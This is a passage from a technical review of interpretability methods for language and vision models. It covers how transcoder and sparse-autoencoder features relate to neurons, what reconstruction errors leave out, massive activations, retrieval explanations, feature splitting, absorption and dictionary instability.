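This overlap matters for attribution because neuron features make up at least about 40 percent of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers of attribution graphs, for all but one of the nine transcoders tested. There, the transcoder adds little beyond a cleaner cut-off. In the first third of the layers, neuron features make up a third or less of the feature nodes. Gemma Scope transcoders still had higher replacement scores than neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that transcoder graphs may be more compact because one feature can combine several neurons.

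### Which features come back after retraining

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second transcoder with different random starting weights should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had one with similar encoder and decoder vectors. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 were stable, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 were stable, and just under half of these were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each sign counts separately, so even a million-feature transcoder found only slightly more stable features than that.

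The result is different for JumpReLU, the type used in the Gemma Scope transcoders. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 were stable but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this without explaining it. Their claim that the reliably learned features are mostly neuron features therefore applies to narrower TopK transcoders, and it would be wrong to dismiss the non-neuron features of a JumpReLU dictionary as noise.

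The training method may also cause some of the instability. In one TopK transcoder, the encoder vectors of neuron features had moved almost completely away from their random starting values, while those of the other features stayed close to theirs, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features of both kinds had moved.

### Comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond

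The Jacobian describes how the output of a layer or a transcoder responds when the input changes. It is the matrix of slopes that says how much each coordinate of the output changes per unit of change in each coordinate of the input. For a transcoder, it is the sum over the active features

J = Σ dᵢ fᵢᵀ

where fᵢ is the encoder vector of feature i and dᵢ its decoder vector. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP layer's own Jacobian on the same token, with each matrix written out as one long vector. An alignment of 1 means that the two respond to any tiny change in the same proportions.

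A sparse transcoder usually can't reach an alignment of 1, because the rank of its Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features, as Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. Suppose an MLP layer with two inputs and two outputs multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 3. A transcoder with one active feature can at best reproduce the first multiplication, which gives an alignment of (4 × 4) / (5 × 4) = 0.8, where 5 and 4 are the lengths of the layer's and the transcoder's Jacobians. The same paper found that the alignment of transcoders for an 18-layer model seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew.

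Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 for a transcoder in Gemma 3 4B. The neuron features alone gave the same value, while the other features alone gave about 0.05. In late layers, keeping the same number of the most active neurons, without any trained correction, matched or outperformed the whole transcoder.

This is the strongest evidence that the other features do not take part in the layer's computation. The measure favors features that copy neurons, though, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, and such a feature copies one of those terms. It also covers only tiny changes to the input, whereas switching off a concept is a large change. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to large changes.

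### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Shabalin and Piotrowski did test the effect of removing features on one task, addition. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which respond periodically to the numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Setting these neurons to zero lowers the model's accuracy from 94.3 to 23.6 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the layer's output, and found 87 in a dictionary of 131,072.

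Of these features, 63 have a decoder vector close to that of one of the neurons, and the other 24 match less well. The researchers subtracted the features' contributions from the layer's output and measured the accuracy again.

| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| Only the 63 well-matched features | 75.2% |
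| Only the 24 other features | no noticeable change |

Removing all 87 features does nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder captures the right part of the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the effect to the 63 features that match neurons well and consider the other 24 artefacts of incomplete training. Their numbers don't quite support this, because the 24 are also relevant to addition. Removing the 63 lowers performance by 19 percentage points, and removing the 24 as well lowers it by another 45. The 24 may be a backup that matters only when the main features are gone, or the model may tolerate a moderate loss and fail after a larger one.

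### Where a learned dictionary might still help

Shabalin and Piotrowski's main results come from dense models, in which every token passes through the whole MLP layer. Many of the strongest open models instead use a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. Such layers can have over 100,000 neurons, about as many as a transcoder has features, and individual neurons may be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the text that most activated the selected neuron contained the two-word phrase in 20.1 percent of cases, compared with none in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models.

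For dense models, they suggest that SAEs on MLP outputs may be a more promising basis for attribution graphs than transcoders, because these SAEs learn fewer neuron features with fewer resources. They did not build such graphs, but they trained two of these SAEs on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found that neuron features accounted for 19.2 percent of activations, even with a looser threshold of 0.5. However, only 4.81 percent of SAE features were stable between the two training runs, and about three quarters of those were neuron features.

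## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out of an embedding

An SAE can reconstruct most of an embedding and still miss what a decision depends on. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and the difference between their scores is r · x, where x is an embedding of length 10 and r is a readout vector of length 1. If the SAE leaves 10 percent of x's squared length of 100 unexplained, the error vector has a squared length of 10, so it is about 3.2 long.

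Suppose that r · x is 2, so the model prefers the first word by a margin of 2. In the worst case, the error points in the same direction as r and contributes 3.2 to the difference. The features and the decoder's bias then contribute −1.2, so by themselves they favour the second word, and the feature attributions would explain a decision the model didn't make. To rule this out from the error's length alone, the error would have to be shorter than 2, which means its squared length would have to be less than 4 percent of x's.

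An error in a random direction would do much less harm. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a random vector of length 3.2 typically has a component of only about 0.11 along any given direction. But SAE errors don't seem to behave like random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts Wes Gurnee's finding that SAE errors increase a model's loss more than random errors of the same length. In later experiments, this gap disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors. An SAE error therefore does about as much damage as a realistic change to the embedding.

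The usual training loss does nothing to prevent this. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, not whether a given target can still be predicted from it. The paper instead fits a new linear readout to each and compares which targets the two readouts can recover. That is a better test of what information survives, but passing it isn't enough for attribution, because the model's own readout stays fixed and may ignore the directions that carry the surviving information.

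*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* trains SAEs only on the directions that affect differences between output scores, and removes the readout's tendency to amplify some of these directions more than others. Its comparisons show that SAEs can learn different features when the same information is scaled differently. The features that explain a decision therefore depend partly on how the researcher chose to measure error.

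### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues made the first close study of the SAE's error, which they call its "dark matter". They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activation vectors, and measured how much of the error a linear function of the original vector could predict. Their main figures are about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its length, but the full results vary more across SAEs. The linear function explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector and 70 to 95 percent of the variance in its squared length.

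A linear function couldn't predict the error this way if the error were noise. Engels and colleagues infer that there are large subspaces, or sets of related directions, that the SAEs mostly fail to learn. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the originals, but that alone doesn't explain the result. If it did, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the original vector, but its cosine similarity with that vector was only about 0.5.

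They then divided the error into the part that the linear function predicts and the rest, which they call the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held constant, wider SAEs had less linearly predictable error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Adding features may therefore never remove the nonlinear error. To test whether it consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the direction they expected, but small.

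Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so researchers can't dismiss the nonlinear part as something the model doesn't use, even if they don't know what it is.

Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. For SAEs of different widths on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying the smaller SAE's error by a constant predicted the larger one's error well. If an important token in a circuit has an unusually large error node, a wider SAE will probably have one there too. A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total FVU by only 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

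For circuit analysis, it is most useful to know where the error comes from. The residual stream at each layer is the sum of the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, so Engels and colleagues tried to predict its SAE error from the SAE reconstructions of those three terms. This explained up to about 10 percent of the error. Some of the error at one site is therefore available as features at another, but most of it isn't.

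An error could also contain the intermediate steps of a computation whose result only becomes a feature a few layers later. One could test this by removing the errors from the earlier layers and restoring the later features to their original values. If the behaviour doesn't return, the errors must matter in some other way. Even if it does return, the errors may instead have contained ordinary features that the earlier SAEs missed.

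### When one direction dominates the score

The error in the opening example was 10 percent of the squared length, and the reported error for many SAEs is much lower. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a very low FVU can be misleading. In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values on a small number of tokens, often the first one in the text. Early MLP layers write these values, which cause later attention heads to attend to those tokens. Because the values are so large, most of the variance of the embeddings can lie along a single direction.

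If w is the share of the variance along this direction, the reported score splits into two parts:

FVU = w × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everything else)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first part of the unexplained variance is close to zero. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the dominant direction's share of the variance, w, is 0.9989, and the SAE misses 33 percent of the rest. The second part is 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, so the SAE appears to explain 99.96 percent of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active features on a middle layer of each model. The last column gives the loss increase in nats.

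| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Reported FVU | FVU of everything else | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.089 |

The Qwen SAE's reported FVU is more than 100 times better than the Gemma SAE's, but the Qwen SAE damages its model more. This is consistent with its worse scores on every other metric.

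The dominant direction matters to the model, so an SAE has to reproduce it, but a TopK SAE can do so equally well in many ways. Suppose the original vector is (6, 0), with the dominant component first. One feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 6 would reproduce it, but so would two features with directions (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), each with activation 3. Removing the second of these two features leaves (3, 1.5), which halves the dominant component and introduces a nonzero second component.

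This distorts a common measure of a feature's importance, which is how much the loss rises when the feature is set to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features by this measure had no close counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Delisle and Tan also removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction, which in the example is the 0.5 or −0.5. In four models, this alone caused 88 to 100 percent of the rise in loss. Most of the apparent importance therefore came from features no longer cancelling each other, which is a property of the SAE rather than the model.

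They used subject-verb agreement to check whether the ranking also gives worse explanations of behaviour. They selected five of the top 50 features, copied their activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, and counted how often the model switched to the other verb. The model never switched in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. After they excluded features that partly align with the dominant direction, the success rates in these models were 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, where the direction is less dominant, the rate was about 65 percent with or without the exclusion.

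The simplest remedy is to leave such features out of the ranking, which requires no retraining. Another is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. For Qwen, this reduced the damage to the model's loss by 44 percent. Adding the old penalty on the sum of activations also works, because several partly aligned features need a larger total activation than one well-aligned feature and so are penalised more. In the GPT-2 SAE, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another training run from 6 to 95 percent.

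How far this undermines published results depends on the SAE. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the FVU outside the dominant direction is typically only 2 to 5 percent higher than the reported FVU, so the circuits that Marks and colleagues found in Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope are probably not much affected. For the newer Gemma Scope 2, it is typically 2.1 times the reported FVU. For Qwen Scope, it is almost 100 times the reported FVU, but only about 3 percent higher when the few tokens with extreme values are left out. The Qwen researchers also left these tokens out when training the SAEs.

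Correcting for the dominant direction doesn't eliminate the rest of the error. In models other than Qwen, the correction lowered that error by less than 5 percent.

### Certifying a reconstruction

An SAE can also be judged by how much of the model's predictive ability it preserves, instead of by its error vector. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace the embedding at one layer with its SAE reconstruction and run the remaining layers as usual. They then use the modified model's loss to derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss on new text.

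They first run some calibration text through the SAE and collect every feature that becomes active into a pool G. On separate text, they then measure the quantities in this inequality:

R(M) ≤ R(G) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's average loss, and R(G) is the loss of a copy that may use only the features in the pool. ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original and the unrestricted copy. η is the share of texts that need a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss on any text. Mixing every prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary keeps Δ finite.

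This follows because the original's loss can exceed the unrestricted copy's by at most ε on average, and the restricted copy differs from the unrestricted one only on texts that need a missing feature. Researchers can measure these quantities only on a sample, so the full theorem includes extra terms that shrink as the sample grows, and it holds with a probability that the researcher chooses.

At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the inequality gives 6.21 + 0.92 + 17.0 × 0.0029, or about 7.2 bits. The correction for a sample of 10,000 texts raises this to 7.9. A uniform guess over the vocabulary has a loss of 17.0 bits, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the certificate as informative. Measuring the model's loss directly gives a tighter bound of 5.5 bits. They use the SAE anyway because a direct measurement would not show whether the SAE preserves what the model has learned.

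Beating a uniform guess is a very weak test. The copy passes it easily at layer 30, but its top prediction there still differs from the original's in a third of cases.

In Llama, layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 can't pass with any amount of text. At layer 4, the copy agreed with the original's top prediction less than 1 percent of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal attribute this to worse reconstructions in early layers, whose errors the later layers then amplify. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made little difference. Part of the failure in Llama may come from their procedure, which keeps the highest-scoring features of every SAE at evaluation, whatever rule the SAE used in training. The copy's loss at layer 4 is 15.7 bits, hardly better than a uniform guess, which suggests that something more than ordinary reconstruction error went wrong.

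The guarantee assumes that the evaluation texts are independent samples from the same distribution as the texts of interest. It applies to an average, so it doesn't certify the explanation of any particular decision. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that it also doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of individual features.

One of their examples shows why that restriction matters. The prompt states that no protein in a tray is insoluble and that the enzyme catalase is one of these proteins. Llama's next token is "insol", the start of "insoluble". With the reconstruction at layer 24, the prediction changes to "a", yet one of the most active features there promotes "sol", "dissolve" and "soluble". A researcher who looked only at the features would find a sensible explanation of the original answer, even though the reconstruction containing those features doesn't produce it.

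### Decisions made by comparing embeddings

In text retrieval, the decision is a ranking. A dense retrieval model turns the query and every document into one embedding each, and ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. If q is the query's embedding, x the document's, and each is the sum of an SAE reconstruction and an error, their dot product is

q · x = q̂ · x̂ + q̂ · e_x + e_q · x̂ + e_q · e_x

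The last three terms involve errors. The first consists of contributions from pairs of features:

q̂ · x̂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ) + terms with the bias

where aᵢ and cⱼ are the activations of features in the query and the document. For cosine similarity, one divides everything by the lengths of q and x. The formula resembles the one for attention scores, without the matrix between the two vectors.

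Pairs of different features can contribute to a match between two texts, so a list of the features they share can be incomplete. Suppose a query activates "divorce" at 2 and "cost" at 1, and a document activates "divorce" at 2 and "lawyer" at 2. Each feature's direction has length 1. The dot product of the directions is 0.3 for "divorce" and "lawyer", 0.2 for "cost" and "lawyer", and 0 for "cost" and "divorce". The shared feature contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The pair "divorce" and "lawyer" adds 2 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.2, and "cost" and "lawyer" adds 1 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. More than a quarter of the total of 5.6 comes from pairs of different features.

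Errors are a particular problem for rankings because the margins can be small. If all embeddings have length 1 and the SAE leaves 10 percent of the squared length unexplained, the document's error alone can change its similarity to the query by up to 0.32, which could easily reverse the order of two documents with similarities of 0.82 and 0.80.

Running the search again with reconstructed embeddings directly measures how much the reconstruction harms retrieval. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) did this for the retrieval model SimLM on MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million passages. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) had earlier done the same for another model, BGE, and also used BEIR, a set of more varied retrieval tasks. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of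 the first relevant document, averaged over queries. A model that always ranks that document second would score 0.5.

| Study | Test | Active features | MRR, original | MRR, reconstructed | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | MS MARCO | 32 | 0.411 | 0.328 | 80% |
| Park and colleagues | MS MARCO | 128 | 0.411 | 0.371 | 90% |
| Kang and colleagues | MS MARCO | 32 | 0.3605 | 0.2984 | 83% |
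| Kang and colleagues | MS MARCO | 128 | 0.3605 | 0.3455 | 96% |
| Kang and colleagues | BEIR | 32 | 0.3699 | 0.2549 | 69% |
| Kang and colleagues | BEIR | 128 | 0.3699 | 0.3407 | 92% |

Park and colleagues' SAE with 128 active features had an FVU of 0.107, close to the 10 percent in the example, and lowered the MRR by a tenth. It mostly disrupted the order of the best results. Even with 32 active features, the share of relevant passages that reached the top 1,000 fell only from 98.6 to 96.4 percent. The reconstruction preserves roughly what a text is about, but is less reliable for ranking two passages that are almost equally relevant.

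Kang and colleagues retained more on MS MARCO, possibly because they trained their SAE partly on the decision. Their loss penalises squared error and also changes in a query's relative similarity to different documents, measured as a KL divergence. They also ranked documents by feature activations, without reconstructing the embeddings. Ranked this way, their SAE reached an MRR of 0.3306, compared with 0.2760 for an SAE trained on squared error only. The lower shares retained on BEIR show that the advantage depends partly on testing the SAE on data similar to its training data.

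The more accurate SAE has features that are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues gave a language model nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded in 85.9 percent of cases for the SAE with 32 active features and in 76.4 percent for the more accurate one with 128. They therefore wrote their feature descriptions for the first SAE, even though it loses a fifth of the MRR.

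People could still use these descriptions. Given a list of features and ten passages, they identified the passage the features came from 94 percent of the time. In another test, they saw a query, two passages, and the features of all three, and had to say which passage the model ranked higher. They were right 90 to 94 percent of the time, but they could also read the passages, so we can't tell from this test how much the features helped.

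Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, test an explanation on the original embedding instead of its reconstruction. Like Marks and colleagues, they change only the part of the embedding that the chosen features describe. They remove from the document's embedding everything that lies along the directions of the features it shares with the query. This lowered the similarity score on all seven datasets they tried. Removing features that are active in the document but not shared with the query raised the score overall.

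Some drop is expected, because the query also has a component along the chosen directions. The comparison with an ordinary SAE is more informative. The features that Cai and colleagues selected had a larger average effect than the same number of features from the ordinary SAE.

One method is meant to find features that an ordinary SAE leaves out. It trains small networks to predict, from a document's embedding, the embeddings of a summary, a statement of purpose, and a list of questions and answers about the document. It then applies one SAE to the original embedding and all three predictions. In one example, a query about Marx's theory of profit matches a passage on surplus value. The ordinary SAE finds only two vague shared features, such as "detailed explanations of concepts". The new method finds "surplus value and capitalist profit", which describes the match much better.

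However, that feature is inactive in the passage's original embedding and becomes active only in the predicted ones, which the retriever never compares with the query when it computes its score. The attribution is therefore less direct than the example suggests, which is why the tests on the original embedding matter. Those tests support the selected features as a group, not the contribution of each one. The explanations are also long, because Cai and colleagues chose 256 active features per embedding as the best compromise between readability, reconstruction and retrieval.

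### What a transcoder can add

Comparing two embeddings involves no MLP layer, so a transcoder has nothing to imitate there, but it can help explain how the layers built each embedding. For a fixed query, the similarity is a linear readout of the document's embedding, with q in place of r. A researcher can trace contributions to this readout back through the transcoder features of the document's encoder, with normalisation and attention fixed as before. This would show which earlier features moved the document towards this query. It would take the query's embedding as given, so explaining why the two match still requires the pairs of features.

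The image model CLIP places images and texts in the same space and classifies an image by choosing the label whose text embedding is most similar to the image's. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (October 2026) trained transcoders for all 12 MLP layers of a CLIP image encoder and of DINOv2, an image model trained without text. The aim was to find out how such models recognise abstract concepts in icons, for example "angry" from a picture of fire and an upset face.

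| | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, average over layers | 92.2% | 98.0% |
| Cosine similarity of the final embedding to the original, all MLP layers replaced | 0.923 | 0.968 |

At a cosine similarity of 0.923, about 15 percent of the new embedding's squared length is perpendicular to the original. CLIP's accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3 to 72.9 percent, but this understates the effect of the transcoders, which changed the top label for 9.8 percent of images. Most of these changes didn't affect the accuracy, either because both labels were wrong or because new errors offset corrected ones. For attribution, agreement with the original model's labels is more relevant than accuracy, since the task is to explain what that model decided, including its mistakes.

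These transcoders are also not very sparse, since their 1,024 active features outnumber the 768 numbers in the vector they reconstruct.

DINOv2's higher scores may not mean that its transcoders are better. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on its image-patch embeddings and found the same problem as in language models. One direction held 96 percent of the variance, and the FVU was 0.013 overall but 0.343 outside that direction. Transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs, where a single direction may be less dominant, so only a separate measurement would show how much this affects the 98 percent.

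The circuits passed a causal test in CLIP. Adding strong noise to the features on the most important paths, up to half of the traced influence, cut the probability of the correct label about sevenfold. The same noise on randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In another experiment, keeping the circuit plus 3 to 4 percent of the active features outside it nearly restored the label's score.

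But each circuit starts from the score of one label and follows only positive contributions. It can show that fire raised the score for "angry", but not why "angry" scored higher than the runner-up. Explaining that would require tracing the difference between the two labels' scores, including the features that lowered either score.

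## How finely the features divide what a model represents

An SAE with no reconstruction error can still give a misleading attribution, because there are many ways to divide the same vector into features. A finer division can separate concepts, for example by having different features for commas and full stops instead of one for punctuation. It can also separate the steps of a computation, so that an explanation distinguishes what different layers did.

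Suppose the MLP layer in block 4 adds 2 units of a "Texas" direction to a token's residual stream, and the MLP layer in block 6 adds 1 more. An SAE after block 8 has a "Texas" feature with activation 3. An attribution to this feature is correct, but a researcher can't tell from the activation that two layers produced it. With an SAE after every block, the researcher would see the activation rise to 2 and then to 3, but not what caused either increase. A transcoder feature in block 4 would write the 2 units, and its encoder vector would show what it responds to.

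From here on, a concept is something the model itself represents, and a feature is what an SAE or transcoder has learned.

### One concept, several features

Larger dictionaries tend to divide concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early example with base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A single base64 feature became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports two features for words starting with the letter L in a Gemma Scope SAE, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L".

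Splitting a feature can change an explanation even if the attributions still add up to the same total. Suppose a single feature contributes 2 to a score on every token that starts with L. After a split, the upper-case feature contributes 2 on half of these tokens and the lower-case feature does so on the other half, so each averages 1 across all of them. A circuit method like Marks and colleagues', with a threshold of 1.5 on the average effect, would keep the original feature but drop both of the new ones.

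Chanin and colleagues don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, because the parts are easy to recognise. Sometimes the finer division is also more useful.

### Features with gaps

Feature absorption is harder to notice. For example, a "starts with L" feature is active on most words that start with L but not on "lion", because a "lion" feature also encodes the first letter.

Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂, so the token "lion" has the vector f₁ + f₂. When the model has to name the first letter, its score for "L" is 4 times the component along f₁.

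| Dictionary | Feature | Decoder vector | Activation on "lion" | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | "starts with L" | f₁ | 1 | 4 |
| Without absorption | "lion" | f₂ | 1 | 0 |
| With absorption | "starts with L" | f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| With absorption | "lion" | f₁ + f₂ | 1 | 4 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector exactly and explain the whole score. But with absorption, the model appears to recognise the word without using a general concept of first letters. An intervention wouldn't reveal this mistake, because setting the "lion" feature to zero also removes f₁ and lowers the score by 4, as the attribution predicts. The attribution is correct for the direction f₁ + f₂, but the label "lion" describes only f₂.

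The gap also matters when researchers remove features, as in SHIFT. If they set the "starts with L" feature to zero, the model can still read the first letter of "lion".

### Why training rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss of a simple SAE. They use a number δ for the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete absorption:

encoder vectors: e₁ = f₁ − δf₂ and e₂ = f₂

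decoder vectors: d₁ = f₁ and d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

On a token with only the general concept, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. On "lion", the activations are 1 − δ and 1, which gives

x̂ = (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ. Let p₁₁ be the probability that a token has both concepts, and p₁₀ the probability that it has only the general one. The average sum of the activations, which the training loss penalises, is

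p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The sum falls as δ rises, so training favours complete absorption. With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

In this proof d₂ gets longer as δ rises, but many SAEs keep their decoder vectors at length 1. With the length fixed, the "lion" feature needs a larger activation, √2 at δ = 1, and the sum is 0.27, so the incentive for absorption is weaker but still present. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their k places for another feature. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in a variant of TopK on artificial data.

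The effect also occurs when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another artificial test, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. The general feature still activated when both concepts were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00.

### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption using first letters because every token's first letter is known. One Gemma Scope feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of the feature's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of S words on which it is active. But the feature is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead.

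The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature is active about five times as strongly, so the two contribute similar amounts along the probe direction. Switching off the "short" feature had a far larger effect on the model's score for the correct letter than switching off any other feature. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature along the probe direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" feature carried information about the first letter.

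"A is for Absorption" used features for a word's first letter to test for absorption, where a specific feature fires in place of a general one. It found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The paper's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and one specific feature clearly dominates. However, first letters are an unusually clear-cut concept, so the rate could be quite different for something like deception.

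### No dictionary size finds the model's own units

Leask and colleagues asked whether an SAE of the right size would find canonical units, meaning a unique, complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. One of the 657 is active on "make sure". Where it is active, the smaller SAE's squared error is 0.589 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's is 0.293 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, in addition to having broader features.

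Larger SAEs have a different problem, because training for sparsity favours features that represent combinations of concepts. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. If it instead learns a feature for each of the nine combinations, it needs only one, which is sparser.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE divided an "Einstein" feature into parts such as science, famous people, German, and words starting with E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance of the decoder vectors, which means that much of what the first SAE had learned was not a combination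 of these parts.

Explanations at different levels of detail can all be correct. If an "Einstein" feature contributes 4 to the score for "Germany", a finer dictionary might attribute 3 to "German" and 1 to "science". The finer explanation shows more about why the model chose the word, while the coarser one shows more directly what in the text led to it. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

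### Different features from the same data

An SAE's features depend on its random starting weights, even when the SAE's size is fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

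Separately trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

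Absorption is probably not the main reason that features differ between runs, because it becomes more common as L0 falls, yet runs overlapped more at a lower L0.

Features that appeared in only one SAE were harder to interpret on average, but some had good descriptions. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. However, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with nearly random directions also score well on several evaluations.

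Two researchers could therefore attribute the same decision to different features, and both attributions could pass an intervention test. If a concept is missing from one SAE's explanation, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Paulo and Belrose compared individual features rather than explanations, so it is unclear how often the conclusions would differ.

### Too few active features

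Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 too low produces the wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between shorter explanations and better reconstruction.

Suppose an SAE can use only one feature per token. Concept A is present on some tokens, and concept B is present on half of those and hardly ever elsewhere. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. A feature for A alone leaves a squared error of 0 on tokens with only A and 1 on tokens with both, for an average of 0.5. A feature with the direction A + ½B leaves an error of 0.25 on both kinds of token, so training favors this mixed feature.

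Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the concepts. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts, and with an L0 of 18, many features were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true concepts had an error of 4.88. Someone who compared the two by reconstruction at equal L0, as is usual, would therefore choose the SAE with mixed features over the correct one.

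A feature for one concept can also contain a negative amount of another concept that rarely occurs with it. In the paper's example, a "French poetry" feature might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter". An attribution for the next word "Potter" would then show French poetry counting against it, even if the model had no such connection.

In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the best L0 seemed to be around 200. The overlap between decoder vectors rose sharply below this value, and classifiers that used a few SAE features performed best near it. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

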